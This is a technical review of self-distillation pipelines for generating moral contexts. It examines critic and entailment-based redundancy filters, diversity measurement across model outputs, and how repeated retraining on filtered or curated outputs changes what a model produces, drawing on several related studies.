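Human raters judged the filtered student's best attempt valid 54 percent of the time, against 51 percent for the unfiltered student's. Rao and colleagues don't say how many contexts the raters judged. With separate random samples, they would need about 2,100 contexts per student to distinguish a three-point difference from chance at the usual 95 percent level. The critic's scores show a larger gap, but they are weak evidence because the filtered student was trained on contexts that this critic scores highly.

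The ten-sample comparison is better evidence. Raters accepted 0.7 more contexts out of every ten from the filtered student, a difference of seven percentage points. So filtering probably helped, and at the least the student lost nothing by training on 58,000 fewer examples. Its rationales were slightly worse, but that difference is also only three points, and the critic never scored rationales.

West and colleagues found a clearer benefit from filtering. Raters accepted 78.4 percent of the statements from a student model trained on all 6.5 million of GPT-3's examples, and 87.5 percent of those from a student trained on only the 2.5 million that the strictest filter kept.

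Results from newer work vary with the task. *Terminal-Universe* (2026) compares training on all of a teacher model's recorded attempts at command-line tasks with training on only those that passed an automatic check. On one set of tasks, filtering cut the data from 35,100 to 25,400 records and barely changed the score, which went from 56.0 to 56.4. On a harder set, it halved the data and raised the score from 53.2 to 55.4. That 2.2-point gain is about as large as the reported spreads of the two scores (2.1 and 2.7 points), so it is only modest evidence that filtering helped. *Self-Verified Distillation* reports a stronger effect for code. Training on unfiltered output made the model worse, while training on filtered output improved it.

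Rao and colleagues removed the critic only when training the first student, on contexts written by GPT-3, the kind the critic had learned to judge. In later rounds, the critic scored contexts written by the students, without any new human ratings. *I2D2* (Bhagavatula, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) used a similar loop to teach a small model general facts such as "birds can fly", but it gives an algorithm that trains the critic on newly rated samples in every round. Skipping this retraining saves money, but the critic's test figures then apply only to GPT-3's writing, whereas students wrote most of the contexts in the released dataset.

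## Removing repeated contexts, and measuring diversity

The critic scores each context separately, so it can accept both "at a barbecue" and its paraphrase "during a cookout". Rao and colleagues remove such repeats with a second filter, which relies on *natural language inference*, the task of deciding whether one statement (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis). For example, "she is driving drunk" entails "she has been drinking", but the reverse doesn't hold, since people can drink without getting drunk.

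A RoBERTa-Large model trained to recognize entailment estimates P(a, b), the probability that context a entails context b. The filter goes through the contexts for one action and one direction in order. It drops context c if P(c, k) and P(k, c) are both at least 0.5 for some context k that it has already accepted. Two contexts that entail each other are true in exactly the same situations, so the later one adds no facts.

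Suppose the student writes five contexts that should make "taking a day off work" more acceptable. The probabilities here are invented, and each compares a new context with "to help a friend in need".

| Context, in order | New entails accepted | Accepted entails new | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| To help a friend in need | – | – | Kept |
| To assist a friend who needs help | 0.97 | 0.95 | Dropped |
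| To help a friend in need leave a flooded apartment | 0.96 | 0.04 | Kept |
| To help a neighbor in need | 0.10 | 0.08 | Kept |
| To recover from the flu | 0.01 | 0.01 | Kept |

The filter removes the paraphrase. It keeps the flooded apartment because entailment runs only one way, since most friends in need don't have a flooded apartment. It also keeps the neighbor because someone can be a friend without being a neighbor, or the reverse. The filter therefore counts four unique contexts, but most people would see only two reasons for the day off, that somebody needs help and that the worker is ill.

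There is a good argument for keeping more specific versions of a context. If the filter dropped contexts on one-way entailment, it would reject "when you're camping in a field of dry grass" after accepting "when you're camping", even though the dry grass makes the fire dangerous. However, keeping specific versions also lets through contexts that add only trivial details.

The filter also ignores rationales, which might have shown that helping the friend and helping the neighbor are good for the same reason. It doesn't compare contexts across actions, so "they are in a vulnerable state" can recur under many actions. The released dataset has 578,000 contexts but only 182,000 different three-word sequences. The contexts average 11.7 words, so they contain about 5.6 million three-word sequences in total, and each different sequence appears about 30 times on average. Ordinary English also repeats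 phrases, so it's hard to tell whether 30 is a lot without a human-written collection of the same size and kind for comparison.

### Which filter runs first

According to the main text of the 2023 paper, the redundancy filter works on contexts the critic has already accepted, but in the algorithm box the filter runs first.

The order in which the critic and the redundancy filter run can change which ideas survive. Suppose the critic gives "to help a friend in need" 0.78 and its paraphrase 0.83, with a threshold of 0.8. If the critic runs first, it rejects the original wording and the paraphrase survives. If the redundancy filter runs first, it drops the paraphrase as a repeat, the critic then rejects the original, and the idea is lost. Running the critic first also takes less computation because it leaves fewer contexts to compare, and comparing ten with each other can take up to 90 entailment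 scores.

### Training without the filter

To test the filter, Rao and colleagues trained versions of the student without it in both rounds of self-distillation. They also trained versions on only the top candidate for each action and direction, instead of up to ten. They sampled ten contexts per input from each student. Human raters judged which were valid, and the researchers used the entailment test to count how many of the valid ones were unique. The last column, which the paper doesn't report, shows the number of unique valid contexts divided by the number of all valid contexts.

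| Student | Training examples | Valid, out of ten | Valid and unique | Unique share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First student | 85,000 | 5.36 | 4.78 | 89% |
| Round one | 434,000 | 6.04 | 5.05 | 84% |
| Round one, no redundancy filter | 492,000 | 5.93 | 4.97 | 84% |
| Round one, top candidate only | 53,000 | 5.74 | 2.54 | 44% |
| Round two | 466,000 | 6.26 | 5.21 | 83% |
| Round two, no redundancy filter | 567,000 | 5.93 | 4.73 | 80% |
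| Round two, top candidate only | 57,000 | 6.13 | 2.16 | 35% |
| Final student | 578,000 | 7.26 | 5.69 | 78% |

In round one, the filter made almost no difference. The filtered student produced 5.05 unique valid contexts and the unfiltered one 4.97. The unique share was the same for both, so the small gap came entirely from the filtered student producing slightly more valid contexts. When the critic judged validity in place of people, the unfiltered student was slightly ahead, with 5.89 to the filtered student's 5.83.

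Round two gives better evidence that the filter reduces repetition. The filtered student produces 5.21 unique contexts, against 4.73 for the unfiltered student. If the unfiltered student had repeated itself no more than the filtered one, it would have had about 4.94, so less repetition explains about 0.2 of the 0.48 gap and higher validity explains the rest. With the critic as judge, the filtered student leads by 6.15 to 5.92 despite having slightly fewer valid contexts, so the whole lead comes from less repetition. The filter probably reduces repetition by the second round, but only modestly.

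Training on several candidates per input matters far more. The students that saw only the top candidate produced nearly as many valid contexts as the others, but only 2.54 of them were unique in round one and 2.16 in round two. We would expect this, because fine-tuning on one answer per input teaches a student to put most of its probability on one answer, while fine-tuning on several teaches it to spread the probability out. The top-candidate students also had only about an eighth as much training data, which could have hurt them in other ways. But a general shortage of data should also have lowered validity, which barely fell.

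### More unique contexts, but more repetition

Rao and colleagues conclude that diversity improves during training, because the number of unique valid contexts rises from 4.78 for the first student to 5.69 for the final one. However, the share of valid contexts that are unique falls from 89 to 78 percent. When asked for ten contexts, the final student produces about one more unique valid context than the first, but also about one more repeat (1.57 instead of 0.58).

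Some of that fall is unavoidable, since a student with more valid contexts has more chances to repeat itself. A simple model gives an idea of how much. Suppose that each valid context is a random draw from N equally likely ideas. The expected number of different ideas in n draws is then

N × (1 − (1 − 1/N)ⁿ).

For the first student, with 5.36 valid contexts and 4.78 unique ones, N is about 19. If the final student drew its 7.26 valid contexts from the same 19 ideas, about 6.17 of them, or 85 percent, would be unique. It actually produced 5.69 unique contexts, which corresponds to a pool of about 13 ideas. By this estimate, the greater number of valid contexts explains about four points of the eleven-point fall in the unique share, and a narrower range of ideas explains the other seven. The estimate is rough because real ideas aren't equally likely and the number of valid contexts varies from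 action to action. Repeatedly selecting a model's outputs and retraining on them is known to reduce diversity in this way.

All of these figures are also weakened because Rao and colleagues measure uniqueness with the same entailment test they use as the filter. A student trained on data filtered for repeats with that test should do well on it, whether or not a person would find the student's contexts more varied. In the human-rated results, people judged only validity. Rao and colleagues defend automatic scoring because they consider diversity "a generally well-defined dimension", but the example of the friend and the neighbor suggests it is not.

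### How similar language models' answers are

Repetition is common in language models. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 open-ended requests and sampled 50 answers to each, using the same nucleus setting of 0.9 as the 2023 student. They measured similarity with *embeddings*, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. A similarity of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. In 79 percent of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models wrote that time is a river.

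In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) question how much of this similarity is real sameness, since any two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary. They compared answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20 and 32 percent of these pairs scored above 0.8. Answers to the same request scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some sameness remains, but less than the raw scores suggest. Jiang and colleagues didn't collect answers from people, so their scores can't show whether people's answers to the same requests would be less alike. Newer models still give similar answers. In a set of 15 that included Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Schaeffer and colleagues found that the similarity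 between answers from the same model averaged 0.805.

They also had a model label what each of 750 metaphors compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of the answers, and the rest were a long tail of comparisons, including sculptors, pickpockets and glaciers. An average similarity score can't distinguish this pattern from one in which all the answers are mild variations of each other. Similarly, a count of unique contexts doesn't show whether one idea dominates across samples.

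Embeddings and entailment would tend to make opposite errors on moral contexts. All contexts for "taking a day off work" are about similar things, so embeddings could score different reasons as similar. Entailment counts two versions of the same reason as different as soon as one fact changes.

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition closer to what a reader wants. Two answers count as different only if someone who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. The researchers labeled 1,100 pairs of answers by this standard and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them. On the remaining 100, it agreed with the human labels 79 percent of the time according to the main text, or 71 percent according to an appendix. By this measure, the leading models of early 2025 gave little variety. Out of ten answers, GPT-4o gave 2.88 different ones on average and Claude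 3 Opus gave 2.04. Small models' answers often varied more, with an average of 6.74 different answers for the smallest Llama model and 3.20 for the largest.

These scores aren't comparable with the 2023 student's 5.69, which comes from different requests and a more lenient test. In one NoveltyBench experiment, three of the models could see their earlier answers and had to give a different one, and they roughly matched the variety of eight people. The 2023 student writes its ten contexts independently, so it can't avoid an idea it has already used. Showing it the earlier contexts might prevent many of the repeats that the filter removes, although its training format would need a place for them.

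### Sameness in moral reasons

Some evidence suggests that models draw on a particularly narrow range of moral reasons. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, mapped 500 high-scoring answers per question by meaning. In the six cases they show, answers to math problems form several separate clusters, while answers to moral dilemmas form one. They also examined a dilemma in which a fashion blogger can advance her career by praising a poorly made dress. Six answers from three differently trained models all weighed her readers' trust against her career and recommended that she write an honest but constructive review and speak to the brand privately.

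Zhang, Liu and colleagues conclude that training for moral reasoning doesn't necessarily need methods that promote diversity. That may be right when the goal is one good answer, but a model that writes contexts has to find several good ones. The crowding of answers may also come partly from the scoring, since a fixed list of criteria for each dilemma determined which answers counted as good.

Other work finds that models' moral reasoning is similarly uniform across questions and languages. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), models explained their answers to six dilemmas, and researchers rated the stage of moral reasoning in each explanation. The average stage differed by only 0.33 between the highest-scoring dilemma, a runaway trolley, and the lowest, stolen food. People's reasoning varies more between dilemmas. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) reports that models' verdicts differ between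 languages, but their reasoning mostly relies on the same ethical frameworks, above all utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences.

Neither study asked models to write contexts. But if their findings also apply to contexts, a student could vary the people, places and objects while relying on the same few considerations, and the entailment test would count nearly all of its contexts as unique.

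### Rewarding variety during training

The redundancy filter affects the student only through its training data. Newer methods use *reinforcement learning*, in which a model generates answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. If the reward measures only quality, the answers tend to become less varied. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters using such a reward, and its NoveltyBench score, the number of different answers out of ten, fell from 5.28 to 2.08.

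Their own method, DARLING, multiplies each answer's quality score by the share of the other answers in its group that differ from it, according to a classifier trained on the NoveltyBench labels. Because the scores are multiplied, an answer gets a low reward if it is either bad or common. If they were added, the result would depend on their scales, and training could favor one at the expense of the other. Trained with DARLING, the same model scored 5.49, and its answers were also better than those of the model trained on quality alone.

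The scores for the five contexts for taking a day off depend heavily on what counts as "different". If only the paraphrase counts as a repeat, the paraphrase and the original each differ from three of the other four contexts, so they keep three quarters of their quality scores, and the other three contexts keep their full scores. If contexts with the same moral reason count as repeats, the four about helping someone each keep only a quarter of their scores, while recovering from the flu keeps its full score. Training would then push the student toward new reasons instead of new people to help.

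MoDA, the method in *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), is the closest recent method to a critic combined with a redundancy filter. It asks a model for six answers under six numbered roles, and rewards variety only in answers that reach a minimum quality. It sets that minimum for each request from the original model's scores. The reward for variety depends on an answer's distance from the most similar other answer, so one outlier can't make up for five near-copies. Asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different shades, 122 percent more than before training.

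Removing each part of the reward in turn showed that both quality and variety were necessary. When the model was rewarded only for quality, its answers were less varied than those of an untrained model given the roles. Rewarding only variety produced the most varied answers of all, but the model's accuracy on standard tests collapsed when it used the roles. This suggests that a reward for variety in moral contexts would also need a good critic, because a model could easily make contexts different by making them bizarre.

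Other methods differ mainly in how they measure variety across a group:

- *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) warns that average distance can reward a few tight clusters that lie far apart. It uses a determinant instead, which measures the volume that the embeddings span and drops to zero if two of them are identical.
- *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026), which is about rewriting training data, measures variety only among valid rewrites and rewards each one for what it adds to the set.
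- *Creative Priming* (2026) multiplies quality by distance from the other answers, and optionally by distance from what the untrained model would have written. That last factor could help with contexts that are different from each other but still predictable.

Most of these measures rely on embeddings, which would probably place the friend and the neighbor close together, as they should. But they might also place "to help a friend move" close to "to help a friend cheat", because the two share most of their words despite being very different morally.

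### Measuring distinct moral reasons

A better measure would first need to define when two contexts count as the same. One option is to adapt the NoveltyBench standard and count two contexts as different if someone who has accepted the first would learn from the second a new *reason* for changing the judgment. Raters would have to see the action, the direction and both contexts, since the same fact can matter for different reasons depending on the action. They could see the rationales too, but shouldn't rely on them, because some are too general to identify the reason.

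Human labels would then be needed to choose which automatic test to trust. Schaeffer and colleagues call for checking measures of sameness in general this way, by collecting people's judgments of similarity, seeing which measure tracks them, and setting the threshold accordingly. For moral contexts, some test pairs should share a reason but differ in their facts, such as helping a friend and helping a neighbor. Other pairs should have similar wording but different reasons. For example, "your mom has a job interview" and "your mom lent you her car last week" both concern a mother, but the first appeals to need and the second to returning a favor. Several people should label each pair, because they may disagree about whether, say, loyalty to a friend is a separate reason from kindness.

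The measure would also need a human baseline. Some actions may have only three or four good excuses, so a student that finds all of them and then repeats itself shouldn't be penalized. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Asthana, Ion and Collins Thompson, 2026) does something similar for artificial tutoring and emotional-support conversations. It sorts real conversations into seven or eight types, based on features such as how often a tutor gives hints or how long a student stays confused, and counts how many of the types appear among the generated ones. For contexts, researchers could ask many people what would make an action better or worse, group the answers by reason, and check how many of the groups the student covers and how much of its output falls into the largest. Unlike NormBank's menus, the groups would come from what people wrote about each action. Doing this for all 115,000 actions would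 be too expensive, but a few hundred would be enough to show whether the student's 5.69 unique contexts contain five reasons or two.

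## Retraining the model on the contexts that survive

The contexts that pass both filters become training data for the next version of the student. Rao and colleagues do this in four stages, each with actions from Social-Chem-101 that no earlier stage used:

1. GPT-3 writes contexts for 60,000 actions. Filtering leaves 85,000 contexts, and Flan-T5 trains on them to become the first student.
2. The first student writes ten contexts per direction for new actions. Filtering leaves 434,000, and the first student trains on them to become the round-one student.
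3. The round-one student writes contexts for another new set of actions. It trains on the 466,000 that survive and becomes the round-two student.
4. The round-two student writes contexts for 94,000 more actions. Rao and colleagues add the data from all earlier stages, apply the stricter threshold of 0.96 to everything, and train the final student on the 578,000 contexts that remain.

Each training run makes three passes through its data and takes about 28 hours on eight graphics processors. In rounds one and two, training continues from the previous student and uses only that student's contexts. The final stage adds GPT-3's contexts back, as at most 15 percent of the data. People write none of the contexts, so human judgment of contexts affects the process only through the ratings that trained the critic.

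Rao and colleagues don't say how many actions rounds one and two used, but the numbers can be estimated from their other figures. In tests scored by the critic, the first student produces 5.63 unique valid contexts per input, and each action gives two inputs, one per direction. At that rate, it would need about 38,500 actions to collect 434,000 contexts. The same calculation for round two gives about 40,000.

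By this estimate, the four stages used more than 230,000 actions, but the final dataset covers only 115,000. The first three stages supplied 985,000 contexts, and the 94,000 new actions would have added over a million more at the round-two student's usual rate, but the final dataset contains far fewer. The stricter threshold therefore probably removed nearly three quarters of the contexts and left about half of the actions without any.

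### Two rounds compared with one

To test whether a second round helps, Rao and colleagues trained another student in a single round. The first student wrote contexts for the actions of both rounds, and the new student trained on all 869,000 contexts that survived. The round-two student trained on the same actions for the same number of steps, but the improved round-one student wrote the contexts for the second half of those actions.

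Human raters scored the two students' best attempts the same, with a validity of 0.62 and a defeasibility score, which counts slight effects as half, of 0.50. When each student wrote ten contexts per input, the round-two student averaged 6.26 valid contexts, of which 5.21 were unique, and the single-round student averaged 6.01, of which 5.08 were unique.

Rao and colleagues conclude that successive rounds produce a better student, because the round-two student leads on almost all of their measures. But it produces only 0.13 more unique valid contexts per input, or about one extra for every 77 contexts it writes. Its lead is clearer in the critic's scores, where 79 percent of best attempts pass, compared with 75 percent. However, a student probably scores higher with the critic if it was trained on contexts the critic selected, and the round-two student has had an extra round of that training.

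The single-round student trained on twice as many contexts as the round-one student, all from the same writer, but human raters judged almost the same number of its contexts valid (6.01 and 6.04 out of ten), and the number of unique ones barely changed (5.08 and 5.05). Once the student had seen about 40,000 actions, another 40,000 made no measurable difference, so the small benefit of the second round probably comes from having a better writer.

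### Where the loop came from

The idea of training a small model on a large model's filtered writing comes from West and colleagues, who called it symbolic knowledge distillation. In ordinary distillation, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible answer. This is practical when the answers are a short list of labels, but there are far too many possible texts to go through, and OpenAI didn't make GPT-3's full probabilities available. West and colleagues used samples instead. Their training tries to minimize

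H(T, S) = average of −log S(y) over texts y that the teacher writes,

where S(y) is the probability that the student gives to text y. The student lowers this number by giving high probability to texts that the teacher writes often, and it reaches the minimum when its probabilities equal the teacher's. Fine-tuning on a large random sample of the teacher's texts approximates this.

Filtering the sample is then equivalent to replacing the teacher with a better one. If T(y) is the original teacher's probability for a text y, the better teacher's probability is proportional to T(y) × A(y), where A(y) is 1 if the critic accepts the text and 0 if it doesn't. In practice, the better teacher may give no answer for some inputs because the critic rejects everything GPT-3 writes, while a student trained on the accepted texts always gives one.

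West and colleagues were surprised to find that the student outperformed its teacher even when no critic had filtered its training data. Raters accepted 73.3 percent of GPT-3's statements and about five percentage points more of the student's. The researchers suggest that training may have filtered out some of GPT-3's mistakes and that the student may have benefited from specializing in one kind of statement, but they leave the question open. They estimate that GPT-3's 6.5 million statements cost about $6,000, compared with $40,000 for a human-written collection of about 600,000.

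West and colleagues trained their student only once. In I2D2, Bhagavatula and colleagues trained theirs repeatedly and no longer used GPT-3 to write the training statements. Instead, GPT-2 XL, a model about a hundredth of GPT-3's size, wrote ten general statements for each of 1.6 million prompts such as "A bicycle has". To keep the statements short, the decoding method penalized connectives such as "although" and the use of more than one function word such as "in" or "of". A critic trained on about 12,000 rated statements then selected the good ones from GPT-2 XL's output. The researchers trained GPT-2 XL on that selection and repeated the process.

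Before filtering, 45 percent of the original model's statements on unseen prompts were accurate. Accuracy rose to 58 percent after one round of retraining and 62 percent after two. Bhagavatula and colleagues stopped there because of limited resources, and they expected each further round to add less.

I2D2 reuses the same prompts in every round, whereas Rao and colleagues use new actions and add the redundancy filter. They also keep the same critic throughout, while I2D2's algorithm retrains its critic each round, although the accompanying text describes only one set of ratings. An ideal student would have nothing more to learn from an unchanged critic after one round.

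### What an ideal student would learn

Let p(c) be the probability that the student writes context c for some action and direction, and let A(c) be 1 if the critic accepts the context and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose that the student writes an unlimited number of contexts, and that training makes it reproduce the accepted ones in exactly the proportions in which they occur. Its new probabilities are

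p′(c) = p(c) × A(c) / Z,

where Z is the total probability of all the contexts that the critic accepts. Dividing by Z makes the new probabilities add up to one.

In the next round, the student writes only contexts that the critic accepts, so Z is 1 and the probabilities stay the same. An ideal student therefore gets the whole benefit of a fixed pass-or-fail filter in one round. It also never learns to write a context that started with zero probability, because multiplying zero by anything gives zero.

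The table applies this to an invented student that can generate five contexts for making "setting a fire" more acceptable. The critic rejects "on a Tuesday" and accepts the rest. The last three columns show the student's probabilities after one round of ideal training with the critic alone, with the critic and nucleus sampling, and with both plus the redundancy filter.

| Context | At the start | Critic only | Plus nucleus sampling | Plus redundancy filter |
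|---|---|---|---|---|
| At a barbecue | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| In your own fireplace | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| On a Tuesday | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| To keep warm in the snow | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| To signal to a rescue plane | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |

With the critic alone, each accepted context becomes 1.25 times as likely as before, so the barbecue remains four times as likely as keeping warm. Further rounds don't change these probabilities.

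Nucleus sampling removes a good context. It works on tokens, but the effect is easier to see if each context is treated as a single token. The probabilities of the first four contexts add up to 0.95, which is past the threshold of 0.9, so the student never generates the context about the rescue plane. The critic would have accepted that context but has no chance to evaluate it. An ideal student then gives it a probability of zero, and later rounds can't bring it back. A real student would still give it some small probability, but nucleus sampling would keep excluding it for as long as it stayed in the tail.

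The redundancy filter evens out how often the remaining contexts appear in the training data. About four of ten samples would be "at a barbecue", and the filter keeps only one of them. Each context therefore counts once if it appears at all. If its probability in each sample is s, the chance that it appears at least once in ten is 1 − (1 − s)¹⁰. This is over 99 percent for the barbecue, 95 percent for the fireplace and 67 percent for keeping warm. Over many actions with these same probabilities, the three contexts would make up 38, 36 and 26 percent of the training data.

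A second round would bring the shares to about 34, 34 and 32 percent. So the claim that one round is enough holds for the critic but not for the redundancy filter, which keeps pushing the surviving contexts toward equal probability.

In this simple model, the student's contexts become more evenly spread with each round. In the real loop, the share of valid contexts that are unique falls instead, so something outweighs the filter's effect. Nucleus sampling could contribute, since it removes rare contexts in every round. More training may also make the students assign higher probability to the contexts they already generate most often. A reason that comes in many versions, such as helping a friend or a neighbor, also gets a copy for each version.

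### Why later rounds still help

Every context in the training data passed the critic, so a student that learned perfectly would write only contexts that pass. Real students fall well short of that. The next table gives the average number of contexts that fail when each student writes ten per input.

| Student | Rejected by the critic | Rejected by human raters |
|---|---|---|
| First student | 3.60 | 4.64 |
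| Round one | 2.92 | 3.96 |
| Round two | 2.40 | 3.74 |
| Final student | 1.60 | 2.74 |

Round one reduced the critic's rejections by 19 percent, and round two reduced the remaining rejections by 18 percent. In each round, the student learned only part of what the critic accepts, so it had more to learn in the next. However, human raters' rejections fell by only 6 percent in round two. Part of what the student learned in that round probably made its contexts more acceptable to the critic but not to people.

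The last stage brought the largest improvement. The critic rejected a third fewer contexts, and people rejected 27 percent fewer. The most likely cause is the increase in the acceptance threshold from 0.8 to 0.96. A stricter threshold accepts a smaller set of contexts, so even an ideal student would have something new to learn from it. The last stage also added new actions and somewhat more data, but doubling both had made hardly any difference to the single-round student. Training a final student with the old threshold would have shown whether the threshold was the cause, but Rao and colleagues don't report doing this.

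Yi and colleagues analyze a simple case in which imperfect learning makes later rounds useful. A model generates numbers from a bell curve, a filter accepts only those within a fixed interval, and the model moves the center of its curve to the average of the accepted numbers. The model can represent only a bell curve of fixed width, so it can't reproduce the sharp cutoffs at both ends of the accepted range.

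Suppose the curve starts with its center at 0 and has a standard deviation of 1, and the filter accepts numbers between 0 and 2. The center moves to 0.72 after one round, 0.92 after two and 0.98 after three, and eventually settles at 1. Every round helps even though the filter never changes, but each helps less than the one before. I2D2's gains of 13 and then 4 points follow a similar pattern, though two rounds are too few to say that the cause is the same.

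Later rounds can also help the model succeed at tasks it had failed completely. Zhou and colleagues trained a model to write complete video games from one-paragraph descriptions, and counted a game as passing if it launched without errors. After the initial training on reference games, only 8.8 percent of the model's attempts at unfamiliar kinds of game launched. Three rounds of retraining with this fixed filter raised the figure to 13.6, 30.9 and 42.2 percent, so the second and third rounds helped more than the first.

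The accepted games came from 48 of the 111 training tasks in the first round, 77 in the second and 101 in the third. As the model improved, the filter had successful games to accept for more of the tasks. To check that the gains didn't come simply from having more data, Zhou and colleagues tried some variations on the first round:

- They replaced the 67 accepted games with exact copies of reference games. The success rate fell to 5.6 percent, which is lower than before the round.
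- They used a lenient filter that accepted almost everything. The success rate was 8.6 percent, so the gain disappeared.
- They took the same number of accepted games from a later version of the model. The success rate rose to 22.4 percent instead of 13.6.

In the moral loop, as in the last of these comparisons, the second round's gain seems to come from a better writer. But the gain is much smaller, probably because the first student was already much better at its task. The critic accepts about 64 percent of that student's contexts, so ten attempts at an action will nearly always include some that pass, leaving few new actions for later rounds to reach.

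A model that improves from round to round may only be getting more reliable at things it could already do. Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, tested this with a small model that had to work out text-editing programs from two examples of their effects. In each round, the model attempted new tasks and trained on those of its programs that passed an exact check. On the easier of two test sets, the first round raised the share of tasks that the model solved within eight attempts by 6.4 percentage points, and the second raised it by 2.3. On the harder set, the gains were 3.2 and 3.9 points.

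With eight attempts per task, the trained model solved more tasks than the original. With 64 attempts, the original overtook it in all four training runs. Strozzi concludes that training concentrated probability on programs that the original model could already find, without enabling it to solve new tasks. The formula for the ideal student implies the same, since a filter can only select from what the model already writes. Zhou and colleagues found no such reversal, but they compared their models at up to 32 attempts, and the original may need more than that to catch up.

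Rao and colleagues didn't run this test for moral contexts. It would involve sampling several hundred contexts per action from the first student and checking whether they include every reason the final student gives. If they do, the later rounds made good contexts easier to get but didn't add any new ones.

### Selecting by score

A pass-or-fail filter treats all accepted contexts alike, whereas other selection methods give better outputs a higher chance of being chosen. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies a model that repeatedly retrains on the outputs people pick, such as an image generator that offers four pictures and lets the user choose a favorite.

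They assume that each picture x has a score r(x), called its *reward*, and that a person picks it from a group with probability proportional to e raised to the power r(x). If the groups are very large and the model learns the chosen pictures perfectly, its probabilities change from one round to the next by

new p(x) = old p(x) × e^r(x) / M,

where M is the average of e^r over everything the model currently produces.

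Suppose that two contexts start out equally likely and that e^r is twice as large for the first. The first context becomes twice as likely as the second after one round, four times as likely after two, and about a thousand times as likely after ten. Smaller groups slow this down. If people choose between only two candidates, half of the pairs contain one of each context, and the first context wins two thirds of those pairs. The odds after the first round are therefore only 1.4 to 1.

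Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r keeps rising and the variance of e^r shrinks to zero. In the end, the model produces only the outputs with the highest reward, in their original proportions to one another. The proof assumes that the reward has an upper limit, that the model gives these outputs some probability at the start, and that it learns perfectly from unlimited data.

A less idealized test used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. In each round, the model generated 50,000 pictures and retrained on 2,500 selected ones. When the reward was a classifier's estimate of how likely a picture was to show an airplane, the model ended up producing almost nothing but airplanes. In another test, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it considered most likely. This reward wasn't designed to favor any class, but the mix of classes still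 became more and more uneven because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others.

Mixing in real pictures kept the classes about equally common, while the average reward still rose at first. Ferbach and colleagues also prove a limit on how far retraining on such a mix can drift from the original data. But if people choose from groups of K candidates, the limit holds only when chosen outputs make up less than 1/K of the training data. For groups of ten, more than 90 percent would have to be original data. Rounds one and two of the moral loop use none.

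The doubling doesn't directly apply to Rao and colleagues' loop, because the loop only checks whether the critic's score is above the threshold, so contexts that score 0.81 and 0.99 count the same. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the process stops changing when all of the model's outputs have the same reward, which agrees here with the calculation for the ideal student.

An imperfect student could still bring back graded selection. Suppose that two reasons for an action are equally common, and that the critic accepts 90 percent of the contexts that use the first reason and 45 percent of those that use the second. After one round, the first reason is twice as common as the second. The ratio would stay at 2 to 1 if the student had learned exactly which contexts pass, but if it had learned only the reasons and worded them as unreliably as before, the ratio would rise to 4 to 1 after the second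 round and 8 to 1 after the third.

Real students are somewhere in between, since their contexts pass more often with each round but still fail fairly often. The loop may therefore favor reasons that are easy to word in a way the critic accepts. The redundancy filter works against this by removing repeated contexts, but only those it detects.

### Alternating between conflicting rewards

Using more than one reward can prevent a model from ending up with a single kind of output. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) extend Ferbach and colleagues' analysis to two groups of people with different preferences. Each selection uses the first group's reward r₁ with probability q, and the second group's reward r₂ otherwise. For large groups of candidates, the update becomes

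new p(x) = old p(x) × [q × e^r₁(x) / M₁ + (1 − q) × e^r₂(x) / M₂],

where M₁ and M₂ are the current averages of e^r₁ and e^r₂.

Dividing by these averages protects the less common kind of output. Suppose that each reward is used half the time and, as an extreme case, that 90 percent of a model's outputs earn reward only from the first group and 10 percent only from the second. The share of the first kind is multiplied by 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and the share of the second by 0.5/0.1, or 5, so each kind makes up half of the outputs after one round. The second group's selections must come from the few outputs it likes, so those outputs can't disappear.

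The general result depends on several assumptions. No output can score close to the best possible under both rewards, and the model must produce some outputs at the start that score this high under each. All other outputs must become less likely in every round. Each reward must also score the other reward's top outputs clearly lower than its own. Falahati and colleagues call it *leakage* when a reward boosts the other's top outputs.

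Under these assumptions, both kinds of output survive if leakage is small compared with how often each reward is used. With no leakage, the first kind's share approaches q. If each reward is used half the time and boosts the other group's favorites at most a fifth as much as its own, each kind's long-run share stays between 37.5 and 62.5 percent. Falahati and colleagues also show that, in the simplest case, the final mix is a weighted *Nash bargaining solution*, a standard model of a fair compromise. It maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, with each side weighted by its influence. A side's gain is how much better it does than if it got only the other side's favorites.

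Their experiments support the main result but show its limits. On CIFAR-10, they measured the variety of classes with entropy, which is 0 if all pictures belong to one class and 2.30 if all ten classes are equally common. Retraining with one preference gave an entropy of 0.03, two equally frequent preferences gave 1.10, and five gave 1.69. But when one of two preferences was used only 30 percent of the time, entropy was 0.04. A 30–70 mix of two classes would have an entropy of 0.61, so the less frequent preference had lost almost all of its influence. In another experiment, with points on a plane, the model converged to a compromise location when the two groups' favorite locations were too close together.

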